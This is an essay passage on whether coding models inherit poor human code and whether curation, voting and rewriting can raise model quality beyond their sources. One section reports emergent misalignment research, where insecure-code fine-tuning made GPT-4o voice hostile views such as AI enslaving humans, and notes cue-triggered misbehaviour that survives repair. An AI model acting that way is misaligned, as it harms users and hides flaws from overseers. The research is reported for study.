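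### Why a model does not simply learn the average

Training rewards a model for predicting each token from everything before it. The model therefore learns to predict what comes next in a particular file, which may be quite different from what comes next in a typical file. So the most probable code is not necessarily the mediocre code that fills most projects, although *AI Is a Mirror of Our Engineering Culture* equates the two.

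Suppose that four fifths of the files in a collection come from careful programmers, who make a mistake in 1% of their functions. The remaining fifth come from careless programmers, who make a mistake in 21%. The overall rate is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%,

which happens to be close to what Semgrep found. Yet hardly any file has a rate near 5%. A model that always wrote mistakes at the average rate would predict both kinds of file badly. It can lower its training loss by picking up signs of which kind it is continuing:

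p(mistake | context) = p(careful | context) × 1% + p(careless | context) × 21%.

With no context, the expected mistake rate for the next function is 5%. If the file already contains ten functions without a mistake, the chance that its programmer is careless falls from 20% to about 2.6%, and the expected rate falls to 1.5%. Other signs, such as clear names, thorough tests and up-to-date libraries, could bring it close to 1%. If the only function so far contains a mistake, the chance that the programmer is careless rises to 84%, and the expected rate to about 18%.

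So the same model should make mistakes at very different rates depending on what comes before. When continuing a careful file, it would write better code than the average of its training data. But its error rate would still be 1%, the same as the careful programmers', and recursive self-improvement would need it to do better. Whether a model can do that, perhaps because different people's errors cancel out, is a separate question.

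The calculation also assumes that mistakes cluster in certain files and can be predicted from the context. But some mistakes are common everywhere. If nearly every programmer forgets that names can contain apostrophes, a context of carefully written code will not help much.

### Whether models continue bad code with bad code

If this account is right, a model should write buggier code after seeing buggy code, even if it can do better. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (OpenAI, 2021) tested this on Codex, an early coding model. Each prompt showed Codex three solved programming problems before a new one. The three solutions were either all correct or all subtly buggy, with errors such as a count that was off by one. Codex made more mistakes after the buggy examples, and adding an instruction to write correct code helped only a little.

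The gap between the two conditions grew as the models got larger. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that larger models wrote more correct code overall, even after buggy examples, but they improved less after buggy examples than after correct ones. In training data, buggy code tends to precede more buggy code, so a larger model that predicts its data more accurately can also reproduce this pattern more accurately.

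OpenAI thought it unlikely that strange input had instead confused the model, because the researchers had chosen kinds of bugs that are common on GitHub.

Another early experiment is harder to interpret. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave models half-finished programs with one suspicious operator, such as a plus where a minus should be. The success rate of one 2-billion-parameter model fell by more than half. But if a model continues such a program in the natural way, the finished program will usually be faulty, even if the same continuation would have worked after a correct beginning. The result therefore mixes imitation of bad code with the difficulty of working around an existing mistake.

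More recent tests measure whether models repeat programmers' specific mistakes. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025), seven models filled in parts of real Java programs where programmers had once made an error. The models were about as likely to write buggy code as correct code, and 44% of their bugs were identical to the original human ones.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues tested whether such repetition comes from having the bug in the training data. They gave several models of 3 to 15 billion parameters the code that came just before a known bug, had them continue it five times, and checked for exact matches. The models produced the bug more often than the fix, even when the training data contained only the fix. This tendency was considerably stronger when the training data contained only the bug, but having only the fix did little to reduce it.

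This is the best evidence here for the objection, since models produced the bugs more often than the fixes even though the fixes were more common in the data. However, the test favors the bugs. Every bug in the sample had looked natural enough for a programmer to write it and for others to overlook it. The fixes also tended to be longer, and a longer statement is harder to match exactly.

The probabilities inside the models are less discouraging. Al-Kaswan and colleagues calculated the perplexity of each version, which is the exponential of the average surprise L and is lower for text to which the model assigns a higher probability. For StarCoder2-7B, the fix had the lower perplexity in 62% of the pairs when only the fix was in the training data, in 44% when only the bug was, and in 57% when neither was. The training data clearly matters, but copying alone would not explain why the model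 favored correct code it had never encountered. Al-Kaswan and colleagues also tried other measures, some of which favored the fix much more strongly, while others were close to even.

Results for larger models fit the simple account less well. The experiments in *SoK* (2025), which covers security problems in AI coding tools, used 200 vulnerable functions and their repaired versions. The models included Qwen3-235B, which is far larger than the ones above. Models given the repaired code as an example reproduced vulnerabilities at least as often as models given the vulnerable code. Whether the bad examples did little harm or the good ones gave little help, the quality of the context mattered less than the calculation with careful and careless files would suggest.

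Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, tested Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, on whole projects. They made two versions of each of six projects, which behaved the same but differed in how clean the code was. In one pair, an automatic checker found 94 problems in the clean version and 2,825 in the messy one. The agent worked on 33 tasks in both versions, ten times each. Its success rate did not depend on the version, but in the clean versions it processed 7 to 8% fewer tokens and went back to files it had already edited about a third less often.

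Three of the six projects were private, so the model could not have memorized them. But the messy projects passed the same tests as the clean ones, so the experiment shows that an agent can cope with ugly code but provides little evidence about code with hidden bugs. Trivedi and Schmitt also did not grade the quality of the agent's code, so its solutions in the messy projects might have been equally messy. They work for SonarSource, the company that sells the checker.

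The contrast with Codex may come from training as much as size. Codex did little more than imitate code, whereas Claude Code can run a program, find that it fails and try again. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that the main influences on a model's bugs include its size, the quality and variety of its training data, and how well it follows instructions. It also warns that the kinds of bugs can change considerably as models develop, so the results from 2021 may not describe current systems.

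### What happens when the flagged code is removed

All these experiments varied the context or compared models with their existing data. Improta and colleagues changed only the training data, which tests more directly whether poor examples cause poor output.

They started with a 1.3-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder that had been pretrained on 2 trillion tokens. They fine-tuned one copy on all 4.4 million Python functions, each paired with an English description. They fine-tuned a second copy on the same data after removing the 219,723 functions that Semgrep had flagged and another 37,253 that Python could not read. Each copy then wrote 551,641 new functions from the same descriptions, and Semgrep checked the results.

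| | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on everything | Fine-tuned on cleaned code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions that Semgrep flagged | 7.09% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Functions that Python could not read | 15.45% | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| HumanEval problems solved | 39% | 51% | 50% |

Removing about 6% of the training examples cut the share of flagged functions by almost two thirds without making the model noticeably worse at solving problems. The one-point difference on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises, is well within the range of chance.

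In one example, both models were asked for a function that turns the number of a vehicle listing into a fixed-length code. The first model used MD5, and the second used SHA-256, a newer method. Both functions worked, but Semgrep flagged the first because MD5 is insecure. It is hard to see what an attacker would gain from a vehicle listing, so a flag can mark a bad habit that poses no actual danger.

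The improvement was also uneven. The published breakdown implies that departures from recommended practice fell by about 75% and maintainability problems by about 71%, but security problems fell by only about 45% and correctness problems by about 32%. The training data therefore seems to explain the model's poor coding practices better than its outright errors.

Some faults came from the model rather than its examples. The model trained on everything often left out the parentheses needed to call a function, or wrote an "if" statement that did the same thing in both cases. These faults were much more common in its output than in the human code. It also produced unreadable code more than eight times as often as the people it learned from. A small model makes its own mistakes when it imitates code, and cleaner examples do not necessarily prevent them.

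It is uncertain how far the result applies to leading models, because this model is tiny by current standards, at 1.3 billion parameters, and the cleaning affected only fine-tuning. The model kept whatever it had learned from poor code in pretraining, which may account for some of the remaining 2.16%. Cleaning the pretraining data, which contains far more code, could have a larger or smaller effect.

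A more basic problem is that Semgrep both selected the examples to remove and graded the model's output. The experiment shows that a model writes fewer of the patterns Semgrep flags if it trains on fewer of them. Improta and colleagues checked 400 of the flags by hand and judged 98% of them to be real problems, so false alarms alone don't explain the improvement. But faults that Semgrep cannot detect stayed in the training data, and nobody knows whether the model wrote fewer of those. The HumanEval score suggests that it did not become more correct in general.

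Even with these limits, the experiment supports part of the objection, because poor examples did lead to poor output. It also suggests that developers can reduce this problem by choosing their training data.

### How strong the wider evidence is

He and colleagues reviewed 114 papers, 67 of which reported links between a property of the training data and a fault in what models write. Of the 101 links reported, only 14 connect incorrect or obsolete examples with incorrect output, and another 10 connect vulnerable examples with insecure output.

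The most frequent complaint, found in 24 of the links, is that the training data had too little material on a language, a library or a type of task. In one study, models succeeded in 56% of cases involving Rust language features from before the end of their training data, and in 33% of cases involving later ones. A model can write outdated code because nobody had written the new kind when its training data ended. Removing bad examples would not help, and the programmers who wrote the old code did nothing wrong.

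Most of the evidence shows association, not cause. Few of the studies changed one property of the data and held everything else fixed. Others compared finished models, or noticed the same fault in public code and in a model's output and suggested that the public code explained the model's fault. For this reason, He and colleagues claim only an association unless an experiment isolated the cause. One of the better-designed studies kept the model, the other data and the number of tokens constant, removed code that would not compile, and found that the resulting model wrote correct programs more often.

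Secrecy about training data is a large part of the problem. Al-Kaswan and colleagues looked at the 50 best models in a public ranking of coding ability and found only two with open training data, both versions of StarCoder2. Outsiders cannot check what the leading commercial models learned from, let alone retrain them without some of it.

The evidence is also thinnest for the qualities that human reviewers care about most. Correctness accounts for 61 of the 101 links, probably because tests make it easy to measure. Robustness, maintainability and understandability together account for six. Only one study connects badly structured training code with badly structured output. It found untidy structure in models' code and suggested uncurated public code as the reason, but didn't test this. One of the two studies on robustness found that generated code was at least as good as the human version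 in 94% of the cases people judged. Models may well inherit bad design from people, but researchers have hardly tested this.

### When insecure code changes more than the code

Training on poor code can also affect what a model does outside programming. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

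As a control, Betley and colleagues trained another copy on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for the code to teach a security class. That model did not become hostile, which shows that the flaws alone were not responsible. The only difference was what the requests implied about the assistant's reasons for writing the code.

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning changed which kind of character the model imitates. During pretraining, a model learns to continue text by many sorts of people, including malicious ones. An assistant that repeatedly gives users dangerous code without a warning resembles a malicious character, and training can most easily make such answers likely by making the model more likely to imitate that character everywhere. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), supports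 this explanation. They found patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to such characters. Strengthening one of these patterns made a normal model misbehave, and suppressing it reduced the misbehavior. This resembles the example of careful and careless files, except that the model infers the author's intentions instead of the author's skill.

Wang and colleagues also reported that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behavior. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) suggests that this kind of repair may be less complete than it looks. Its experiments included mixing insecure code with examples of helpful and honest behavior, and training on such examples afterward. Models trained in these ways could behave well in general but still misbehave when a prompt contained particular cues.

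When AI trains its successors, bad code in the training data could make the next system less trustworthy as well as lower the quality of its code, and ordinary tests might not reveal the loss of trustworthiness. But ordinary human code differs greatly from the code in the experiment. Every one of Betley's 6,000 examples contained a flaw that the assistant kept from the user. In public collections, only a small minority of the code has known security flaws, and most of those flaws come from programmers who didn't notice them.

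## Can a model write better code than the people it imitates?

The ceiling claim, that a model cannot write better code than the code it learned from, sounds almost obvious for a model that only imitates. But the claim could put the ceiling at any of three heights:

- The average ceiling: the model's code is no better than the average author's.
- The best-author ceiling: on each task, the model's code is no better than what the author who is best at that task would normally write.
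- The data ceiling: the model's code contains no technique better than those that already appear somewhere in the data.

A model that handled databases like a database specialist and graphics like a graphics specialist would write better code than the average author, but no better than the best author in each field. If it also avoided the specialists' occasional mistakes, it would outperform the best authors too, perhaps without using any new ideas. The objection that public code is mediocre depends on the assumption that a model can't do better than the average author it learned from.

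### How errors cancel

Suppose three programmers each have to choose between two ways of handling an empty list, only one of which is correct. Each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, more often than any one of the three programmers. The figure rises to 83.7% with five programmers and about 98% with 25.

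When people's errors are scattered among many wrong answers, the correct answer can win without a majority, as long as it gets more votes than any single wrong one. But voting can also reduce accuracy. If each of the three programmers is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time.

A language model can produce much the same effect without holding a vote. If 70% of authors continue a piece of code in one way, a well-trained model gives that continuation a probability of about 0.7. Normal sampling picks continuations at these rates, which is like asking one author at random, so it does no better than the average author. Users can make the output less random by lowering a setting called the temperature, τ. This raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

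p_τ(x) = p(x)^(1/τ) / Σ_y p(y)^(1/τ).

At a temperature of 0.25, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.7⁴ = 0.2401 and 0.3⁴ = 0.0081, or 97% and 3% after rescaling. As the temperature approaches zero, the model almost always picks the most common continuation, the one that would win a vote among the programmers it imitates.

### Weak chess players and a stronger model

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) works out when this lets a model outperform the people it imitates, which requires the model's average score to exceed the best single expert's. This is harder than breaking the average ceiling but easier than breaking the best-author ceiling, because the best expert overall may not be the best at every task.

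Their theory assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer any question and that the model learns the mixture of answers perfectly. At normal temperature, such a model can never beat the best expert, because its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which cannot exceed the highest of them. At a low enough temperature, the model can beat the best expert if, and only if, always choosing the most probable answer would.

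This condition holds for a single expert who knows the right answers but sometimes picks at random, and for a group of specialists who guess outside their own fields. For example, suppose a database programmer and a graphics programmer face equal numbers of questions from each field, with ten possible answers to each. Both score 100% in their own field and 10% in the other, averaging 55%. On every question, their combined answers give the right answer a probability of 0.55 and each wrong answer 0.05, so a model trained on them is right almost every time at low temperature. The example assumes that guesses are random, which is generous because people outside their field often make the same beginner's mistake.

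Zhang and colleagues tested the theory by training small models on written records of chess games from the website Lichess. Each model trained only on games between players rated below one cutoff, which was 1000, 1300 or 1500. The researchers didn't give the models the rules or the players' ratings. They then rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

Chess models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a level of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. At normal temperature, neither outperformed the players it had learned from. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. This makes sense if weak players move reasonably well until they blunder, and different players blunder differently. Even at low temperature, the model limited to 1000 chose Stockfish's preferred move only 30% of the time, compared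 with 23% at normal temperature.

The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that those games had too little variety. A 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but random errors don't explain the difference between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. They found that players' moves in common positions varied less in the games with the higher limit. However, most positions in the middle of a game occur only once, so this measurement mainly covers openings and endings. The models were also small and played without seeing the board, which might have kept them near 1500 regardless of the data.

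Zhang and colleagues write that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. The Programmable Mutter newsletter essay *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?* links the paper to a broader view of AI as a way of organizing human intelligence rather than an equivalent to it. That view seems to fit the chess models, which made fewer blunders than their players but had no source of better moves.

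### Picking the right expert and combining skills

A follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes three ways a model can outperform its sources: canceling out their errors, picking the right expert for each case, and combining knowledge that no single expert had. The researchers tested all three with facts about invented people and places, which the models could not have known beforehand. Simulated experts wrote the training text, each getting a fixed share of the facts right.

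Errors canceled out even when the experts were very poor. When each of 100 experts was right about only 20% of the facts, a model at temperature zero answered more than 80% of questions correctly, because the experts' wrong answers varied widely.

A model can do well even when many people share the same misconception, if it follows those who know better. In the second experiment, experts wrote mostly about the facts they knew. Even when each knew only 1% of the facts, a model trained on enough experts became almost perfectly accurate. In principle, this works without a low temperature, but it requires people to write more about the subjects they know best.

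Programming probably meets this requirement in some areas and not in others. Few non-specialists write the core of an operating system, but almost every programmer writes a log-in page at some point, and beginners may well write more of them than security specialists do. Cunningham (2023) notes in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* that a model would do worse than the average person on subjects where the least accurate people talk the most.

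The third experiment used questions that no expert could answer alone. For example, a question might be where the author of a book was born, when one expert knew only the author and another only the birthplace. A model with a billion parameters got 34% of these questions right, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it got more than 60% right. A coding model might similarly combine one programmer's knowledge of a file format with another's fast search method. The combined code could be better than anything either programmer would have written, even though both parts were in the data. Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills.

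In principle, imitation could go further than this. The web page *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* points out that people record events they could not have predicted, as the astronomer Tycho Brahe did. A model that predicted such records well would have to understand the events better than the people who recorded them. Programmers publish similar records, including error messages, running times and program output. A note on the page mentions that AI systems have since done original mathematics, but leading models also learn from scored attempts, so that work doesn't show what imitation alone can do.

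Cunningham made a similar argument in 2023 and knew of no clear example. He also noted that a model that had found a pattern in the planets' movements might predict an observation correctly but still give the wrong answer when questioned as if it were a scientist, because it would imitate what the scientist would say. Similarly, a model might be able to predict that a program will crash and still write it, because a programmer probably would have.

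### Low temperature and voting on code

Lowering the temperature helps with short programs. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, after pretraining only. The model solved 33% of the HumanEval exercises with normal sampling and 52% at a low temperature, which *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) gives as 0.25. It had no tests to guide its choices, so the whole improvement came from favoring code to which it already assigned a high probability. Its most likely programs were therefore much better than its typical ones, but the experiment did not compare them with programs by the people it had learned from.

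However, a low temperature sharpens the choice of each token, which is different from taking a vote on whole programs. Suppose that 40% of authors solve a task with the same library call, and the other 60% write a loop in one of five equally common ways. The library call is the most common program, since each version of the loop has only a 12% share, but most programs begin with a loop. At a temperature of 0.25, the model would begin with a loop 84% of the time. If the sharpening applied to whole programs instead, the model would choose the library call 96% of the time.

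Karan and Du designed a method that approximates this second kind of sharpening by repeatedly rewriting parts of an answer and favoring more probable versions. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's score to 62%. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) later found in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that such methods do not really sample from the intended distribution. On mathematics and science questions, they got most of the benefit just by repeatedly keeping the most probable partial answers. The theory behind the method may therefore matter less than the fact that a model's more probable answers tend to be better.

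Voting on the exact text of programs works badly. *Why Search When You Can Transfer?* (2026) gives the example of loops over `range(n)` and `range(0, n)`, which do the same thing but count as different answers. When there was no clear majority, a model asked to find the consensus sometimes combined several programs into one that did not run.

Comparing what the programs do works better. In *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) had a model write 64 programs for each problem, ran them on the same inputs, and picked the program whose outputs agreed most with the others'. The method had no access to the correct outputs. For one small model, the share of problems solved rose from 31% to 41%. At least one of the 64 programs was correct for 49% of the problems, so the vote sometimes chose a wrong program over a correct one. This model had further training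 after pretraining, so the exact numbers are weak evidence about pure imitation.

### When programmers make the same mistake

Software engineers once hoped that separate teams writing the same program would make different mistakes, so that a vote among the programs would be highly reliable. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program to decide whether radar signals justified launching an interceptor missile. Every program passed more than 99% of a million tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as would be expected if they had failed independently.

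The students had not copied from each other, yet about half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Four students assumed they could compare the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which fails in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people into the same error.

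Still, no more than eight of the 27 programs failed on any one test, so a vote among all of them would have been right on every test. A shared mistake would win the vote only if it were the most common answer.

AI systems make shared mistakes too. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by coding agents and found 429 tests on which several programs failed together, compared with 115 expected by chance. Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million tests, but the average would have been below one if the failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from parts of the instructions that were hard or ambiguous. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that groups of three programs achieved only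 43% of the gain in reliability that independent failures would bring, and less than 30% when the same model had written all three.

If most programmers make the same mistake, a low temperature makes a model repeat it more often. Suppose that 70% of programmers build a certain kind of database query in a way that allows SQL injection. A model would write the insecure version 70% of the time at normal temperature and, by the same calculation as for the empty list, 97% of the time at a temperature of 0.25.

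Nobody seems to know how often the majority is wrong in real code. Improta and colleagues' scan flagged only about 5% of Python functions, but most functions never query a database or scramble a password, and the result of a vote depends on how common the mistake is among those that do. Careful surrounding code can also shift the vote toward the safe version.

### Rare solutions and questions of design

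Lowering a model's temperature makes it favor common answers, which suppresses unusual mistakes but also good ideas that few people know. If 5% of programmers use a much faster algorithm, a model at normal temperature writes it about once in 20 attempts, but at a temperature of 0.25 it does so about once in 130,000. A user could keep the temperature at normal and ask for many programs, but would then need a way to identify the good one other than popularity, such as timing each program.

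Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, use the term "popularity trap" for a vote's tendency to favor common wrong answers. For each of 525 bugs in real Java projects, they had ten models propose ten repairs each, then kept ten of those repairs. The table shows how many bugs had at least one kept repair that passed the tests.

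| How they chose ten repairs | Bugs with a passing repair |
|---|---|
| Most similar to the other repairs | 22–25 |
| One from each model | 97 |
| Most probable according to the models | 116 |
| As different from each other as possible | 152–167 |
| All 100 repairs, with no selection | 205 |

Similarity here mostly means similar code, which is a poor indicator of similar behavior. The models' probabilities were a better guide and are closer to what low-temperature sampling uses. But selecting by probability still missed many repairs that a more varied selection included.

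Many design decisions have no correct answer for a majority to find. Programmers disagree about how to divide a system into parts, what to store and what to recalculate, and how much to prepare for future changes. The best choice often depends on facts about the project that are not in the code. If four designs are about equally common, the small lead of the most popular one is almost no evidence that it is better. Lowering the temperature would make the model choose that design more consistently, which may help people who read its code, but would not improve the design.

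### Which ceiling remains

A model trained only to imitate people can do better than its average author whenever different people make different mistakes or the people who write most about a subject know it best. It can't do better where most authors make the same mistake, unless the context leads it to imitate those who know better.

A model can also outperform the best programmer it imitates, especially on long programs. Suppose a program requires 20 decisions and even the best programmer gets each one right 95% of the time. That programmer would write a flawless program 36% of the time. If other programmers make mistakes in different places, a model that always makes the most common choice could get nearly every decision right. But this corrects only occasional mistakes, and the best programmer would still do better on problems that hardly anyone understands.

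The best-supported limit is the data itself. Canceling programmers' errors and imitating the experts among them can only draw on what is already in the data, and combining their skills produces new programs from known parts. A model might learn something no programmer knew from records of how programs behave, but none of these experiments shows an imitative model doing that and then using what it learned to write better code.

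The improvement is also hard to repeat, which matters for a loop of self-improvement. Once a model always makes the most common choice, its output has no scattered errors left for a successor to cancel. Launer and colleagues saw something like this when they trained a model to match the results of its own votes. Its score on a single attempt rose from 31% to about 37%, but voting then added only 2 to 4 points, down from 10 before training. The share of problems it could solve at least once in 64 attempts did not rise, and may have fallen slightly. Training made the model more reliable at what it could already do, but it also reinforced errors where most of the model's programs agreed on a wrong answer.

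## Selecting and rewriting the training code

The objection's second premise, that much human code is poor, matters only if models have to learn from that code unfiltered and unedited. Developers choose which code goes into a training collection, and they increasingly have other models rewrite it first. If AI systems can do this work, AI research can improve the quality of the training data.

### From public code to training data

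*Seed-Coder* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) describes most of the process for a coding model with 8 billion parameters. ByteDance first removed duplicate projects and files, including near-copies, and then files with syntax errors. These two steps cut the data by about 98%, so the number of projects on GitHub is a poor guide to what a model learns from.

ByteDance next filtered the code by quality. It had DeepSeek-V2-Chat, another company's general-purpose model, score a sample of 222,066 files from 0 to 10 for readability, modularity, clarity and reusability. Files that mostly held settings or data got a zero, as did code generated by another program. ByteDance then trained a much smaller model to predict these scores and used it to score all the files. It dropped only roughly the lowest-scoring 10%, which left about a trillion tokens in 89 programming languages.

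ByteDance used a model rather than hand-written rules to select code, partly because programmers disagree about the rules. Long comments, for example, may help a model learn what code does, or they may dilute the code. Code can also look fine but be wrong. In one of ByteDance's examples, a neatly documented function should print "Freezing" when the temperature is below zero, but it checks whether the temperature is both below 0 and above 1, so it never prints the word.

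Some developers then rewrite the code they have kept. According to The Decoder's *Qwen3-Coder is Alibaba's most agentic coding model to date*, Alibaba trained Qwen3-Coder on 7.5 trillion tokens, 70% of them code, and used its previous model, Qwen2.5-Coder, to clean and rewrite the data. For the model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA had a Qwen model rewrite all of its raw Python code. The Qwen model also translated Python programs into C++, and training on the translations made NVIDIA's model better at C++.

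Finally, a model can write new material based on existing code. In *CodeAlchemy*, Gupta, Prasad and Panda (2026) made more than 500 billion tokens this way, including programming exercises, requests to debug or extend a particular file, long conversations between a developer and an assistant, and step-by-step records of what programs did as they ran. They ran the exercises to check them and discarded about 28%.

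They also had a model score the original files, which other researchers had already filtered for educational value. In most languages, the average was below 5 out of 10, which supports the second premise. After rewriting, files scored about 8 regardless of their original score. However, the model that gave these later scores was a larger version of the one that rewrote the files, so the high scores may just reflect preferences the two models share.

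### The early evidence from phi-1

In 2023, many developers were improving coding models by making them larger and training them on more code. Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried better data instead in *Textbooks Are All You Need*. They found that many public Python files made little sense without other files, only set constants, or buried the interesting part in a long, poorly documented function.

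Gunasekar and colleagues had GPT-4 rate about 100,000 files by how much a beginner could learn from them, and trained a simple classifier to predict the ratings. They used the classifier to select about 6 billion of 35 billion tokens. They then had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, write just under a billion tokens of Python textbooks and a smaller set of exercises with solutions. Its output would otherwise have been repetitive, so they varied the topics, intended readers and function names.

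The table shows how a model with 350 million parameters did on the HumanEval exercises.

| Training data | HumanEval problems solved |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered public code | 12% |
| Filtered public code | 18% |
| Filtered code and textbooks | 20% |
| The same, then fine-tuning on the exercises | 45% |

The model trained on unfiltered code stopped improving at 12%, even though it trained for more than twice as long as the one trained on filtered code. Phi-1, a larger model with 1.3 billion parameters, reached 51% after all the stages. GPT-3.5, which wrote phi-1's textbooks and exercises and made many errors in them, scored 47%.

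So a model can do better than its teacher on a narrow test. But the exercises had the same format as HumanEval, and phi-1's advantage over StarCoder, a model trained mostly on ordinary public code, came mainly from problems that resembled the exercises. On the 71 HumanEval problems with a close match among the exercises, phi-1 solved 82% and StarCoder 58%. On the other 93, phi-1 solved 27% and StarCoder 29%. A separate team also wrote 50 unusual problems, and when GPT-4 graded the solutions, phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%.

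StarCoder is 12 times larger than phi-1 and was trained on over 100 times as much data, so a tie is still a good result for phi-1. Gunasekar and colleagues removed 40% of the exercises, including any even vaguely similar to HumanEval problems, and the retrained model still scored 45%. Better data clearly made learning more efficient, but the 51% score overstates how well phi-1 could program.

### Filtering compared with rewriting

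Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of each step separately in *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*. They continued pretraining Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model from Meta, on 50 billion tokens, about 8 billion of which were Python code. They repeated this with different versions of the Python code and changed nothing else.

| Python code in the training data | HumanEval problems solved |
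|---|---|
| Raw files from The Stack v2 | 36.9% |
| Only files without syntax errors | 37.9% |
| Only those that PyLint also rated at least 7 out of 10 | 39.5% |
| Only those that a large model also rated at least 6 out of 10 | 39.5% |
| PyLint-filtered files after a rewrite for style | 48.6% |
| The same files after a second rewrite for content | 54.0% |

The syntax check and PyLint together discarded about 40% of the files and improved the score by less than 3 points, or about four exercises. Scoring by a large model added practically nothing, although it took almost as much computing time as the first rewrite. The two rewrites added about 14 points. Filtering first wasn't essential, since a style rewrite of the raw files gave 46.5%.

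The rewriter was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model. In the first pass, it applied Google's Python style guide, giving the code clearer names, comments, smaller functions and proper error handling. Models trained on the result still wrote code that called nonexistent functions and used slow algorithms. In the second pass, the rewriter therefore supplied missing parts, chose faster algorithms, and replaced trivial programs with more instructive ones. Fujii and colleagues had tried to do everything in one pass, but the rewriter tended to follow only some of the 19 instructions.

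Later work had similar results. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) compared filtering by a model with filtering by rules over 500 billion tokens, ten times as many as Fujii and colleagues used. Filtering by a model gave modestly better results on most tests, and the researchers suggest that filtering alone may not be enough. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports that rewriting web pages about programming and related subjects raised scores from 54% to 63% on one set of programming exercises and from 36% to 48% on another that covers several languages. Scores rose by only 2 points on a test of predicting what programs do.

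All of these scores measure whether short programs work, and Improta and colleagues found that other qualities can change without affecting such scores. Fujii and colleagues did not measure whether their models wrote more secure code, and they warn that insecure patterns may remain in the data. A style rewrite could easily leave the SQL injection flaw in the log-in function, because the function is already short and readable.

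### Whether the rewriter must be better than its student

The student may have improved because it learned from a stronger model. Llama-3.3-70B, which rewrote the code, has almost nine times as many parameters as the student. When it replaces a slow algorithm with a fast one, it adds knowledge that wasn't in the original file. Fujii and colleagues point out that their data contained only code, with no questions or answers, so the student was not just learning to follow instructions. But the student could still have learned better algorithms from the rewriter. To test this, they would have needed a rewriter no better than the student.

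The Qwen result is harder to explain this way, because the rewriting mostly removed advertisements from web pages and repaired their layout. Part of the benefit seems to come from presenting existing knowledge more clearly. But the rewriting model was again much larger than the student.

If rewriting only transferred ability, it would help weaker developers catch up with the leaders but not move the leaders forward. Gupta and colleagues' student models, for instance, remained well behind their teacher, gpt-oss-20b. The teacher gave a better answer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 39% of realistic programming requests, while their 3-billion-parameter model did so for 8%.

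For recursive self-improvement, a model has to prepare training data that makes its successor better than itself. This is possible in principle because a model can improve a file it could not have written, so the successor can learn from both the programmer's knowledge and the model's corrections. Qwen2.5-Coder cleaned data for the stronger Qwen3-Coder, which in turn rewrote web pages for Qwen3-Coder-Next. However, Alibaba changed many other things between Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen3-Coder, including the model's size and its reinforcement learning, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the cleaner data contributed.

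Whether a chain like this keeps improving depends on how many faults each rewriter fixes and how many it adds. Let e be the share of functions with a fault. Suppose that a rewriter fixes a fraction f of the faulty functions and adds new faults to a share g of all functions. After the rewrite, the share is

e′ = (1 − f) · e + g.

If 5% of functions are faulty at first, and each rewrite fixes 60% of the faulty ones (f) but introduces faults into another 0.5% of all functions (g), the faulty share falls to 2.5%, then 1.5%, then 1.1%. It levels off at g/f, about 0.8%, however many times the same rewriter repeats the work. To go lower, the rewriter has to improve. If training on cleaner code produced a successor that fixed 80% of faults and added half as many new ones, the limit would fall to about 0.3%.

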